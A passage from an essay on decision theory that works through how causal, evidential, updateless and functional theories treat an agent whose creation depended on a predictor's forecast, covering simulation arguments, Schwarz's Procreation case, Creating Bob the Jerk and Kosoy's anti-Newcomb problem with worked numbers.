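where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is its initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows *S*. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. What it has learned still affects what it does, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different beliefs. But what it has learned doesn't affect which strategy is best.

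Whether this leads G to take one box depends on what "initial" means. Meacham offers three readings, the most literal of which takes *ic* to be the agent's first actual credence function. If G is certain that it exists as soon as it believes anything, this reading gives 1,200 against 1,100, and the rule gives the same result as ordinary updating. A builder could make G initially uncertain whether it exists, but then G's choice would depend on how its builder had set it up.

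On another reading, *ic* contains the credences that G ought to have if it had no evidence. If "I exist" counts as evidence, these credences leave open whether G is created, and the evidential version of the rule compares 990 with 120 and recommends one-boxing. Meacham's remaining suggestion is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. This raises the same question, because existing may be part of G's situation.

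So only the reading with no evidence clearly gives G a standpoint from before its creation, and nobody ever occupied that standpoint. H existed then, but H may not have wanted what G wants. Some object that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes. He thinks the rule must be judged by how plausible its advice is, and he concedes that some of it is counterintuitive, such as the advice to take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem.

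A causal version of the rule must specify a time as well as a set of credences. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a Newcomb problem in which the predictor bases the forecast on the agent's genes. Once the agent is born, committing to one box has no effect on the forecast, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. It recommends taking one box only if the choice is evaluated from before the agent's birth, when one could imagine intervening on the genes. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based causal theory that does not condition on certain observations, and recognises that such a theory must explain what a policy is and where in time it belongs.

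### When G might be the prediction

So far, G has inferred from its own thinking that Prometheus created it. That inference fails if Prometheus makes his predictions by simulating G.

Cooper and colleagues quantify the simulation argument that Neal makes about Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, its expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so an agent following causal decision theory takes one box.

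To apply this to the shared example, we need a simulation that makes Prometheus right 90% of the time. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin, then either simulates the agent or decides at random. Suppose Prometheus simulates G with probability 0.8 and creates G if the copy takes only box B. With probability 0.2, he instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to create G. He then creates a one-boxer with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and a two-boxer with probability 0.1, as before.

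The copy hears Omega's speech and thinks the same thoughts that a created G would think. So "I am thinking" no longer implies "Prometheus has created me". G can update on everything it knows and still be unsure whether it is the copy. Let *q* be its credence that it is. If G is the copy, taking one box causes Prometheus to create an agent, which is worth 1,100 if that agent also takes one box. If G is the created agent, taking one box loses 100. One-boxing is better for a causal agent if

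*q* × 1,100 > (1 − *q*) × 100,

that is, if *q* is more than 1/12.

How large *q* should be depends on how an agent should form self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which of several indistinguishable positions it occupies. Under Generalised Thirding, also called the Self-Indication Assumption, the agent's credence in each position is proportional to the expected number of agents in it. If G's policy is to take one box, there are 0.8 expected copies and 0.9 expected created agents, so *q* = 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. Under the rival view, Halfing, the agent first calculates the probability of each possible world, given that it contains at least one such agent, and then divides that probability equally among the agents in that world. This gives *q* = 4/9, or about 0.44. Both values are far above 1/12, so G doesn't have to resolve this dispute.

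An evidential agent also changes its answer. If G takes one box, Prometheus creates G whether or not G is the copy, so one-boxing is worth 1,100. If G takes both, the chance that Prometheus creates G is only one in nine, so two-boxing is worth about 133. Some decision theorists reject combining evidential theory with this kind of updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* responds to their objections. One is that the combination exposes an agent to diachronic Dutch books, which are sets of bets that the agent accepts one by one at different times and that together guarantee a loss.

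The causal argument also requires that the copy be unable to tell that it is a copy. If a created G would remember a childhood that the simulation left out, a G with such memories can set *q* to zero, and it again chooses between 1,100 and 1,200.

It works only if the copy also cares about the created agent. If the copy cares only about itself, the 1,100 disappears from the calculation and the causal agent takes both boxes. With *q* at 0.47, the copy has to give the created agent's utility a little more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Cooper and colleagues attach utility to how the whole problem ends, so the copy and the original want the same thing. This assumption is natural when the copy is earning money for a person who already exists, but it is stronger here because the copy must want another person to come into existence.

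### When a causal agent recovers the best prior policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this kind of reasoning works. They compare it with the *ex ante* optimal policy, which is the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated before anything has happened and conditional on the agent having that policy. A causal agent instead evaluates its present act while assuming that it will follow its policy everywhere else. A policy is ratifiable if, on that assumption, no other act looks better than the one the policy prescribes.

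In the shared example with Generalised Thirding, a G that expects to take one box would lose about 465 by switching to two. A G that expects to take both boxes has *q* = 8/9, because Prometheus rarely creates such agents, and it would gain about 1,056 by switching to one. One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, since no mixture of the two is ratifiable either. A causal agent with these beliefs can settle only on one-boxing, which is also the *ex ante* optimal policy.

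Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that every *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable when the problem involves only exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this to other kinds of dependence. They describe each thing that responds to the agent's policy by a dependence function, which gives its behaviour for each policy the agent might have. If *x* is the probability that G takes one box, the dependence function for Prometheus is 0.1 + 0.8*x*. Their results vary with the shape of the function:

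| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with non-negative coefficients | A finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly, and every *ex ante* optimal policy is ratifiable |
| Continuous | Simulations can approximate it as closely as desired, and some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the *ex ante* optimal ones |
| Differentiable | Suitable self-locating beliefs make every *ex ante* optimal policy ratifiable, even without a model of explicit simulations |
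| Possibly discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the *ex ante* optimal policy ratifiable |

In the last row, "reasonable" means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, regards its act as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. The positive results also assume that everything that responds to the agent randomises independently each time it acts, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary.

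The function for Prometheus equals 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), so it belongs in the first row. Suppose instead that he creates G with probability 0.9 if *x* is at least one half, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The best prior policy is then to take one box exactly half the time, which is worth 0.9 × 1,150 = 1,035. But this function jumps at one half, so it doesn't belong in the first row and the positive results don't apply to it.

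Even where the theorems apply and the best policy is ratifiable, other policies may be ratifiable too. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twin bank robbers, Dorothea and Theodora, who must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first occasion, and betrays Dorothea if she testifies either time. Each time, she chooses as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation. Three of her policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. Of all the policies she could have, the last is the best and the second is the worst. A causal agent could settle on either and see no reason to change its act.

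If Prometheus runs no simulation, G would need much stranger beliefs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, including a prediction in someone's mind. They allow this even when the agent has observations that the prediction lacks, since otherwise a causal agent could fail to cooperate with its twin just because their shoes were different colours. If G followed this suggestion, it might give some credence to being a forecast that Prometheus had worked out from G's genes, even if that forecast involved no thinking.

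Their most general theory, Generalised Generalised Thirding, gives more weight to predictions that respond more strongly to small changes in the agent's policy. For any one problem, it allows infinitely many sets of weights, all of which make the same policies ratifiable. That makes it hard to read the resulting credences as estimates of where G is, because G could change them without learning anything and would still have the same reasons to take one box.

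## Updateless and functional decision theory

Once G takes its existence as given, the chance of its creation drops out of the comparison. An updateless agent keeps that chance in, because it chooses a whole policy by its prior beliefs. In symbols, it adopts the policy π that maximises

Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π).

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*. *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, and *U*(*w*, π) is the utility of what happens in *w* if the agent's policy is π. The agent's observations only determine which entry of the chosen policy the agent uses, and do not appear in the sum.

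The Prometheus example needs only two worlds, one in which he reads G's blueprint correctly (prior probability 0.9) and one in which he misreads it (0.1). A one-boxing G exists only in the first world, and a two-boxing G only in the second. The sum therefore gives the same values as the comparison before any update, 990 for taking only box B and 120 for taking both, so an updateless G takes only box B.

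### Policies and functions

Wei Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses counterfactual mugging to show how an agent decides without updating. An AI has $100 and Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000 if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that updates on seeing heads keeps its $100, because it can no longer receive the $10,000. An AI running Dai's algorithm hands over the $100, because the algorithm still counts the tails branch. If Omega predicts well, a policy of paying leaves the AI with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

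An agent of this kind can still learn from what it sees. Dai also describes an AI that predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score assigns red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red, and 3/8 on the third if both were red. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities. The two methods give different results when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in branches where it observes something else or never exists.

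Dai's first version chose an output only for the input the agent received, which can fail when outputs for different inputs have to be coordinated. Suppose two copies of an agent receive tickets marked 1 and 2 and win only if they choose different doors. Each copy, considering only its own ticket, has no reason to prefer either door. A follow-up post in February 2010 revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, such as "left on 1, right on 2", which solves the problem. In the Prometheus case, G has only one possible observation, so both versions give the same answer.

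Functional decision theory reaches that answer by a different route. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Let *F* be G's decision function and *x* what G has observed. G then picks the act *a* that maximises

E(*U* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)).

Here "do" marks an intervention. The agent uses G to work out what would follow if the function returned *a* wherever anyone computes it. Suppose two identical twins in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent treats its twin's act as fixed and defects. A functional agent cooperates because it sees that if the reasoning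 they share ended in "cooperate", both would cooperate.

In the Prometheus case, supposing that *F* returns "both" also changes Prometheus's forecast, and with it the chance that G exists. The expected utilities are again 990 and 120. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this kind of dependence from mere correlation by asking whether a causal agent would accept a binding commitment offered before the event correlated with its choice. The agent would accept a commitment to one-box before Newcomb's predictor looked at it. It would reject a commitment not to smoke, however early, because abstaining doesn't remove a lesion. By this test, Prometheus is like Newcomb's predictor, because a causal G that could commit itself while its blueprint was still on his desk would commit to taking one box.

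### Accuracy and the value of non-existence

How far the answer depends on the invented numbers is easy to work out. Let *r* be the probability that Prometheus reads a blueprint correctly. One-boxing is worth 1,100*r* + (1 − *r*)u₀ and two-boxing is worth 1,200(1 − *r*) + *r*u₀, so one-boxing is ahead by

2,300*r* − 1,200 − (2*r* − 1)u₀.

If u₀ is zero, G should take one box whenever *r* is above 12/23, or about 52%. Prometheus needs to do only slightly better than chance because existing is worth ten times as much to G as the money in box A.

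| Accuracy | Only box B (u₀ = 0) | Both boxes (u₀ = 0) | Two-boxing is better if u₀ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 550 | 600 | any value |
| 0.60 | 660 | 480 | 900 |
| 0.90 | 990 | 120 | 1,087.5 |
| 0.99 | 1,089 | 12 | about 1,099 |

The last column matters for readers of *You're in Newcomb's Box* who would hate to die but would not mind never having existed. One way to model them is to set u₀ at 1,000, which is what existing is worth to G before it opens any boxes. With 90% accuracy, one-boxing is then worth 1,090 and two-boxing 1,020. The advantage of one-boxing shrinks from 870 to 70, and it disappears if Prometheus is right less than two-thirds of the time. The remaining advantage comes only from the money, since G can't open a box unless it exists.

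Some people's indifference goes further, and they care only about how their life goes if they have one. For them, the branch without G should count the same as the branch with G, whichever policy G has, so no fixed u₀ is right. V(π) then reduces to u(π), and an updateless G takes both boxes for 1,200 instead of 1,100. Its preferences lead it to the same choice it would make if it updated on its existence.

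An impartial agent might also have a high u₀. One commenter on the post pointed out that if he had never lived, someone else would presumably have been alive and happy instead. If Prometheus replaces every rejected candidate with an equally happy person, an impartial G loses almost nothing by being rejected. Under updateless decision theory, G should comply only to the extent that it prefers a world containing itself to the world that would have existed instead.

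### A creator who never errs

If *r* = 1, no two-boxer ever exists. An evidential agent that updates on its existence then cannot compare its options, because E(*U* | created, takes both) conditions on an event with probability zero. G cannot describe the alternative consistently, because "Prometheus never errs, he created me, and I take both boxes" is a contradiction.

The policy of taking both boxes is still well defined, because it assigns an act to Omega's speech even if no world contains both that speech and a G with that policy. Prometheus can work out from the blueprint that the person would take both boxes on hearing the speech, and file the blueprint away. The policy therefore leads to a consistent world in which G was never created, and its value is u₀. If u₀ = 0, taking one box is worth 1,100 and taking both is worth 0, so G takes one box.

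This works because the maximisation treats π as a variable. Each candidate policy belongs to some possible agent, and the modeller has already specified what H would do with each one. Functional theory starts from a particular function, *F*. If *F* returns "only B", it can no more return "both" than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal 7,337, so G has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false to compare its options. Updateless theory has the same problem if the agent has no table of c(π) and must work out from H's source code how H would respond. *Towards a New Decision Theory* assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

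### Suppositions that are logically false

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He says philosophers have no good model for supposing impossible propositions, and gives several reasons to doubt that functional decision theory can do without one.

In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it, and from a contradiction everything follows. If G reasoned that way about *F* returning "both", it could conclude that Prometheus would have rejected it, that he would have created it, and that box B would contain a round square. The supposition also makes G's probabilities incoherent. G must remain certain of elementary arithmetic while it weighs its options, but arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Under the supposition, G would therefore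 give probability 1 to some axioms and less than 1 to what they imply, which no ordinary probability function does. This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the paper that they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce, because the theorem requires suppositions to leave probabilities coherent.

It is also unclear what G should hold fixed. Suppose *F* takes one box from Omega and also pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. If G supposes that *F* takes both boxes, does *F* still pay the driver? If not, G might take one box because it would otherwise be left in the desert. Schwarz warns that functional theory could then recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

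Defenders can reply that G does not know what *F* returns until it has finished deliberating. Until then, both outputs are possible as far as it can tell, and it can work out what each would imply for other computations it knows about. Sometimes it can prove the link. If two programs differ only in the names they give to colours, swapping the names turns any run of one into a run of the other, so their choices must correspond. Similarly, to judge from a series of tests whether a large number is prime, one needs to know how likely the results would have been if the number were composite, even when it is in fact prime. These examples show that such reasoning can be useful, but they don't supply a general rule. And if G were good enough at mathematics to prove in advance what it would do, it could no longer treat both outputs as possible.

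Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem". It could be false without being impossible, and it suits the Prometheus case well, because Prometheus examines what kind of agent each blueprint would produce. But if G merely conditions on being that kind of agent, the smoking lesion problem returns, because being the kind of agent who smokes is evidence of cancer. The result would be an updateless version of evidential theory, which functional theory is supposed to differ from.

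Critics were still raising this objection in 2026, particularly about predictors that resemble the agent without running the same program. If Prometheus uses a rough model of G, functional theory needs a criterion for whether that model's output would change if *F*'s output changed. Statistical correlation can't be the criterion, since the theory treats lesions as irrelevant because they are merely correlated with smoking. One defender replied that causal theories have a similar gap, because nobody has defined an intervention without referring to causes. That may be so, but people agree far more often about the effects of moving a lever than about what would happen if an algorithm had a different output.

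The philosopher William MacAskill argues that this gap can make functional decision theory's recommendations arbitrary. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post by Heighn, quotes and answers his argument. In MacAskill's example, a physical feature *S* causes people to one-box and, by a separate route, causes money to be in the box. Functional decision theory treats *S* like a lesion and recommends two-boxing. In a second version, another agent looks at *S* and puts the money in the box on that basis. If the theory switches to one-boxing because an agent is now making predictions, MacAskill thinks the switch is arbitrary, since *S* still determines both the person's choice and whether the money is there.

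Heighn denies that there is a switch, arguing that two-boxing remains correct because an agent that only looks at *S* doesn't compute the decision-maker's function. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid objects that this agent still predicts what the decision-maker's brain will output, with the same payoffs and odds as an agent that ran the algorithm.

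In the Prometheus case, a functional G's choice depends on how Prometheus evaluates the blueprints for embryos, which are sets of genes. If he checks each one for a gene that usually goes with one-boxing, G regards its creation as independent of *F* and takes both boxes, as a causal G would. If he works out what the grown person would decide, G takes one box. Omega does not say which method Prometheus used.

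### Procreation

Schwarz's best-known case replaces the predicting god with a father. In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, and he is sure that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would probably not exist. He would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He therefore concludes that the theory should recommend having children, and he has them.

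Schwarz objects that agents who follow functional decision theory have much worse lives here than agents who follow causal decision theory. A causal agent treats his father's decision as fixed, so he stays childless and is happy.

Heighn puts numbers on the case. Life without children is worth $1,000,000, life with children is worth $100,000, and never existing is worth nothing. The son matches his father with probability 0.99. The functional agent then compares

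0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 (having children)

with

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 (not having them)

and has children. The causal agent takes his existence as certain, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and does not. Heighn puts the causal agent's advantage at $990,000, though his own figures make it $1,000,000 − $99,000 = $901,000.

On the same figures, the son should have children only if the probability that his decision matches his father's is above 10/11, or about 91%. Few real sons could be that confident that their fathers had reasoned exactly as they do. At 99%, he should have children only if he values non-existence at less than about $90,800, which is close to the $100,000 value of the miserable life. So functional theory does not recommend accepting a life that he ranks below never having lived. The life is miserable compared with the childless one, which he would almost certainly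 not have had.

Heighn mainly replies that Schwarz compares agents in two different problems. Because the father follows functional theory, a functional son's existence depends on how he himself decides, while a causal son exists however he decides. If the father is a causal agent instead, the advantage reverses. Functional sons can then stay childless without putting their own existence at risk, while causal sons probably never exist, because their fathers decide the same way they do.

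Heighn proposes Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever decision procedure the son uses, so every son faces the same choice between $99,000 and $10,000. Sons who follow functional decision theory have children and live miserably. Sons who follow causal decision theory choose not to have children, but almost none of these sons exist, because their fathers made the same choice. Heighn concludes that functional decision theory beats causal decision theory in this version.

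A commenter objected that "you already exist", so the son deciding whether to have children knows he is alive. To call the functional agent the winner, Heighn must assume that people should care about how many possible branches contain them. The commenter suspected that caring about this is just a preference, which no decision theory can prove right or wrong.

Heighn answered that the decision procedure runs first in the father, and that a son exists to run it again only if it returns "have children". A son who is certain to decide exactly as his father did must therefore have children, so he has nothing left to decide. This answer is convincing only when the match is perfect. With a 99% match, a son can exist and stay childless without contradiction, and he would be $900,000 better off than a son who has children. Heighn then has to rely on the average over all possible sons, the standard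 the commenter rejects.

### Deciding before one exists

omnizoid makes the objection with a harsher creator, who makes only people predicted to cut off their own legs. The agent prefers life with legs to life without them, and life without them to never existing. Heighn accepts that a functional agent would cut off its legs. To omnizoid this is absurd, because the agent already exists when it decides.

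Heighn replies that the procedure also made the decision in the creator's head. *Notes on Can you control the past* argues more generally that people can affect only what comes after their earliest appearance in the world, but that their decision algorithm, a much smaller fragment of them, may have run long before they were born. On this view, something that determines G's choices ran in Prometheus's mind, though G itself did not. The two sides dispute whether G should identify with that fragment. omnizoid's agent cares about keeping its legs, which the fragment never had.

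A newer version, from 2026, replaces creation with waking from sleep. Everyone on Earth falls asleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each person and wakes those who, thirty years later, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. The sleepers already exist, so nobody can dismiss the case by saying that a person who never existed has lost nothing. Functional theory still seems to recommend cutting off the leg after thirty years awake, and its critics find this just as absurd. Defenders answer that "it can't help you now" is also an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to choose by a policy whose benefit has already arrived, as well as about the value of non-existence.

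*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating functional theory as a theory of which commitments to make, rather than as a rival to causal and evidential theory. This is easy to accept for blackmail, since someone who can bind themselves not to pay before a near-perfect predictor decides whether to threaten them should do so. It fits G less well, because only a designer could have made the commitment in time, by building G to take one box.

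The claim that one-boxers do better needs an assumption about which predictors exist, even when it is meant as advice to a designer. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, where the boxes look the same but the demon puts the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take two boxes in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Those disposed to one-box in the original get $1,000, and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000.

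A god could choose whom to create in the same way. Suppose a rival as accurate as Prometheus creates only people who would take both boxes if they heard Omega's speech about Prometheus, and gives them lives worth 1,000 in which they are never offered the boxes. Let *s* be the prior probability that Prometheus has G's blueprint, and *t* the prior probability that the rival has it. Being a one-boxer is worth 990*s* + 100*t*, and being a two-boxer is worth 120*s* + 900*t*, so one-boxing is better only if 870*s* is more than 800*t*. If the rival is just 9% more likely than Prometheus to have the blueprint, an updateless G should take both boxes, even after Omega tells it that Prometheus created it.

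Schwarz thinks that without further information about the world, nobody can say which demon an agent is more likely to meet. A commenter replied that people constantly judge each other's character to decide how far to trust each other, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is a reasonable point about human society, but much weaker evidence about the motives of beings who create agents.

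### How much a creator may demand

The $100 that Prometheus asks G to give up is trivial next to a life. To see how far an updateless agent would go, let *E* be the value of existing without meeting the demand and *k* the cost of meeting it. Complying is worth *r*(*E* − *k*) + (1 − *r*)u₀, and refusing is worth (1 − *r*)*E* + *r*u₀. G should comply if

*k* < (*E* − u₀) × (2*r* − 1)/*r*.

With *E* = 1,000, u₀ = 0 and 90% accuracy, the limit is about 889. As Prometheus becomes more accurate, the limit approaches *E* − u₀, the amount by which G prefers living to never having lived. G would therefore comply with a perfect creator even if complying took away nearly all of that amount.

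The self-mutilation case that Katsaris raised in a comment on *You're in Newcomb's Box* comes close to this limit, because Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time. An updateless G with *E* = 1,000 and u₀ = 0 should accept any injury that lowers its utility by less than 999.8, even if the million dollars it gives up is worth as much to it as its life. Katsaris said that he would take the money. There might be 10,000 people who choose mutilation for every one who takes the money, but he knew that he was one of those who take it.

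That last remark is weaker than it seems, because an agent that is still deciding can't use its confidence about what it will choose as a reason for choosing it. The same reasoning would support mutilation for someone who expected to mutilate himself. Katsaris's position is attractive because he already exists and would gain nothing further by mutilating himself. An agent that cares only about how its life goes if it exists can consistently agree with him. But an updateless agent that cares strongly about having existed has to accept the injury or deny that its choice and the prediction are linked in the right way.

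The formula also assumes that H fixes the demand before looking at G. If H reads G's policy before deciding what to demand, G can gain from a policy of refusing anything above, say, half of *E* − u₀. An H who would rather create G on those terms than not at all will demand no more than that. But Prometheus had a large set of blueprints. If he could easily find a more compliant agent among them, G's policy of refusing would only lead him not to create G.

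### Creating Bob the Jerk

In the cases so far, G accepts a loss itself. In the Creating Bob the Jerk problem, posted on LessWrong in June 2012, G must also decide whether to create someone else. Omega gives G a machine that can create Bob, who is unpleasant and would make G's life worse. But if Bob existed and G did not, Bob would use such a machine to create G, provided that G would do the same for him. In other possible worlds, then, Bob is H. The question is whether G should create Bob because of what Bob would have done.

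Let *Y* be G's daily utility without Bob and *X* the amount by which Bob lowers it. Suppose that worlds where G exists first and worlds where Bob exists first have equal weight in the prior, and that non-existence is worth zero. If G's policy is to refuse, G gets *Y* in its own worlds and nothing in Bob's, an average of *Y*/2. If G's policy is to create Bob, each creates the other and G gets *Y* − *X* in both. Creating Bob is at least as good when

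*Y* − *X* ≥ *Y*/2, that is, when *Y* ≥ 2*X*.

G should tolerate Bob if he spoils no more than half of what its days are worth.

A commenter imagined Prometheus drawing up plans for both Bob and G and tossing a coin to decide which of them to create. The problem also works without Bob. Prometheus could tell G, "I flipped heads and just created you", and add that on tails he would have created G only if he expected G to give him $100. This is counterfactual mugging with existence as the reward. If existing is worth 1,000 and G pays only after heads, paying gives an average of (900 + 1,000)/2 = 950, and refusing gives 500.

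The coin makes the two branches equally likely. Without it, the equal weights need defending. Let *g* be the prior weight of worlds where G exists first and *b* the weight of worlds where Bob does. Creating Bob is worth (*g* + *b*)(*Y* − *X*) and refusing is worth *gY*, so G should create him only if

*X*/*Y* ≤ *b*/(*g* + *b*).

If G's worlds outweigh Bob's by a thousand to one, Bob may cost G no more than about a thousandth of its daily utility.

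Several commenters thought the weights should be about that lopsided. Updateless agents often use a prior that favours worlds with shorter descriptions, and Bob's description seems to contain G's, because he is defined as someone who would create G specifically. With such weights, G also wouldn't have to fill the universe with every imaginable person who might have created it. Others replied that G has to describe Bob in some detail just to notice the problem, so the two descriptions might be about equally long. And if Bob also finds a machine left by Omega, he doesn't need to know G's description, although his odd willingness to use the machine still makes him somewhat less likely.

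Another commenter argued that the bargain is incoherent because, by definition, G creates Bob, so Bob can't exist in a world without G. That objection works if Bob has only one possible origin, but a prior over all computable worlds also includes worlds in which someone just like Bob came about in another way.

An opposite character raises a more serious difficulty. Anti-Bob creates G and leaves it in peace if G would refuse to create Bob, but creates G and tortures it if G would create him. Let *n* be the prior weight of Anti-Bob's worlds and −*T* the utility of a day of torture. G should now create Bob only if

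(*b* − *n*)*Y* ≥ (*g* + *b*)*X* + *nT*.

If Anti-Bob is as likely as Bob, G should not create Bob for any positive *X*. The commenter who invented Anti-Bob admitted that he is less likely than Bob, since describing him requires describing Bob's bargain first. But a less likely Anti-Bob can still change the answer. Take *g* = *b* = 1 and *n* = 0.1. With *T* = 0, the condition becomes *Y* ≥ 2.2*X*, which is close to the original bound. With *T* = 5*Y*, it becomes *Y* ≥ 5*X*, and with *T* = 9*Y* or more, G should not create Bob for any positive *X*. The bound of one half therefore holds only if G has some reason, such as Prometheus's coin, to give Bob's worlds the same weight as its own and Anti-Bob's almost none.

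## Choosing as a rational creator would have programmed

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) can't compare policies until it knows which events depend on its policy. The usual rule is that an agent controls whatever runs its source code. Vanessa Kosoy (2015), in *Identity and quining in UDT*, argues that this rule picks out the wrong events in some problems, and that an agent should identify itself by its origin instead. G would then ask which program a rational creator would have given it.

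### Quining

To look for its own source code in the world, a program needs a copy of that code. It can't simply contain one, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers get around this with a trick called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It also works in English:

Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

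Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole text, including the quotation. A program can likewise rebuild its full source code from a set of instructions and a description of them.

The ordinary updateless formula depends on this trick. Let *A* be G's program, and let *U* be a program that represents the universe and outputs a utility. On receiving input *i*, G finds the policy π that maximises

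E(*U* | *A*(*j*) = π(*j*) for every input *j*)

and outputs π(*i*). This formula is supposed to define *A*, yet *A* appears inside it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that such definitions are circular and that quining resolves the circularity. The expectation also covers logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations that G hasn't had time to finish.

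Because the condition mentions *A*, G treats every run of *A*, anywhere in the universe, as something it controls. Kosoy finds this strange because a programmer who installs an AI in a robot knows where the AI is, so she has no obvious reason to let it identify with something else that has the same code.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

In Kosoy's example, Omega fills the two boxes by simulating an ordinary updateless agent in the player's place, without examining the player. Box A holds the usual $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent takes only box B. For an updateless player, this is Newcomb's problem, because the simulated agent reasons exactly as the player does. The updateless player takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

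The LessWrong user drnickbone had already posed this problem for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). Box A could hold as much as $1,000,000, in which case the other agents would win twice as much as the timeless agent.

drnickbone argued that the simulation version is as fair as Newcomb's problem, since the reward depends only on which boxes the player takes. It would plainly be unfair if Omega instead left box B empty whenever it detected a timeless agent. Commenters replied that even in the simulation version the players don't have the same information, because only the timeless agent has to wonder whether it is the simulation. One commenter imagined a copy of the agent whose code differs only in a comment, which the computer ignores. The copy could see that Omega had simulated a different program, and could safely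 take both boxes. But Omega could simulate the new copy instead, and agents that tell themselves apart this easily might also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Kosoy argues that source code gives the agent too little information about which thing in the world it is. The agent's creator had more information, because she knew she was building the player and not the simulation inside Omega. If an updateless agent could rewrite itself before playing, its own decision theory would lead it to replace that theory and become a two-boxer to gain the extra $1,000.

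This seems to contradict a theorem in *Understanding Trust* that an updateless agent choosing whole policies never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself. But *Understanding Trust* assumes that two policies are worth the same if they lead to the same outward behaviour. The anti-Newcomb problem violates this assumption if the simulated agent never gets the chance to rewrite itself. An agent that starts as a one-boxer and rewrites itself to take both boxes collects $1,001,000, because its simulation still one-boxes, while an agent whose original policy was to take both boxes collects only $1,000, because its simulation two-boxes.

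### What makes a decision theory correct

Kosoy uses the name XDT for the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be. If Omega simulates an XDT agent instead of an ordinary updateless one, the player can win the following amounts:

| | Player takes only box B | Player takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| XDT recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XDT recommends both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

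Kosoy expects an XDT agent to take both boxes and leave with $1,000. For her, the correct algorithm is the one a rational creator should build, meaning that building it pays at least as well as building any other. A programmer who is about to build a player cannot change what XDT recommends. If XDT recommends both boxes, box B will be empty whichever player the programmer builds, so a two-boxer would get $1,000 and a one-boxer would get nothing. If XDT recommended one box, it would fail Kosoy's test, because a two-boxer would make $1,000 more.

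The commenter Manfred thought XDT should take one box, since $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 and an XDT agent's reasoning determines what Omega's simulation does. He said that Kosoy was looking for a fixed point, an answer that remains best once we assume XDT gives it, while Manfred was looking for the answer that pays most.

The table has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with XDT's recommendation in place of the forecast. Kosoy's argument compares payoffs within a row, much as a causal agent compares payoffs for a fixed forecast. She can reply that the cases differ because Newcomb's predictor examines the player, while Omega's simulation does not depend on what the programmer builds. That defence is weaker if the programmer uses XDT to decide what to build, because the programmer's decision is then tied to the simulation's.

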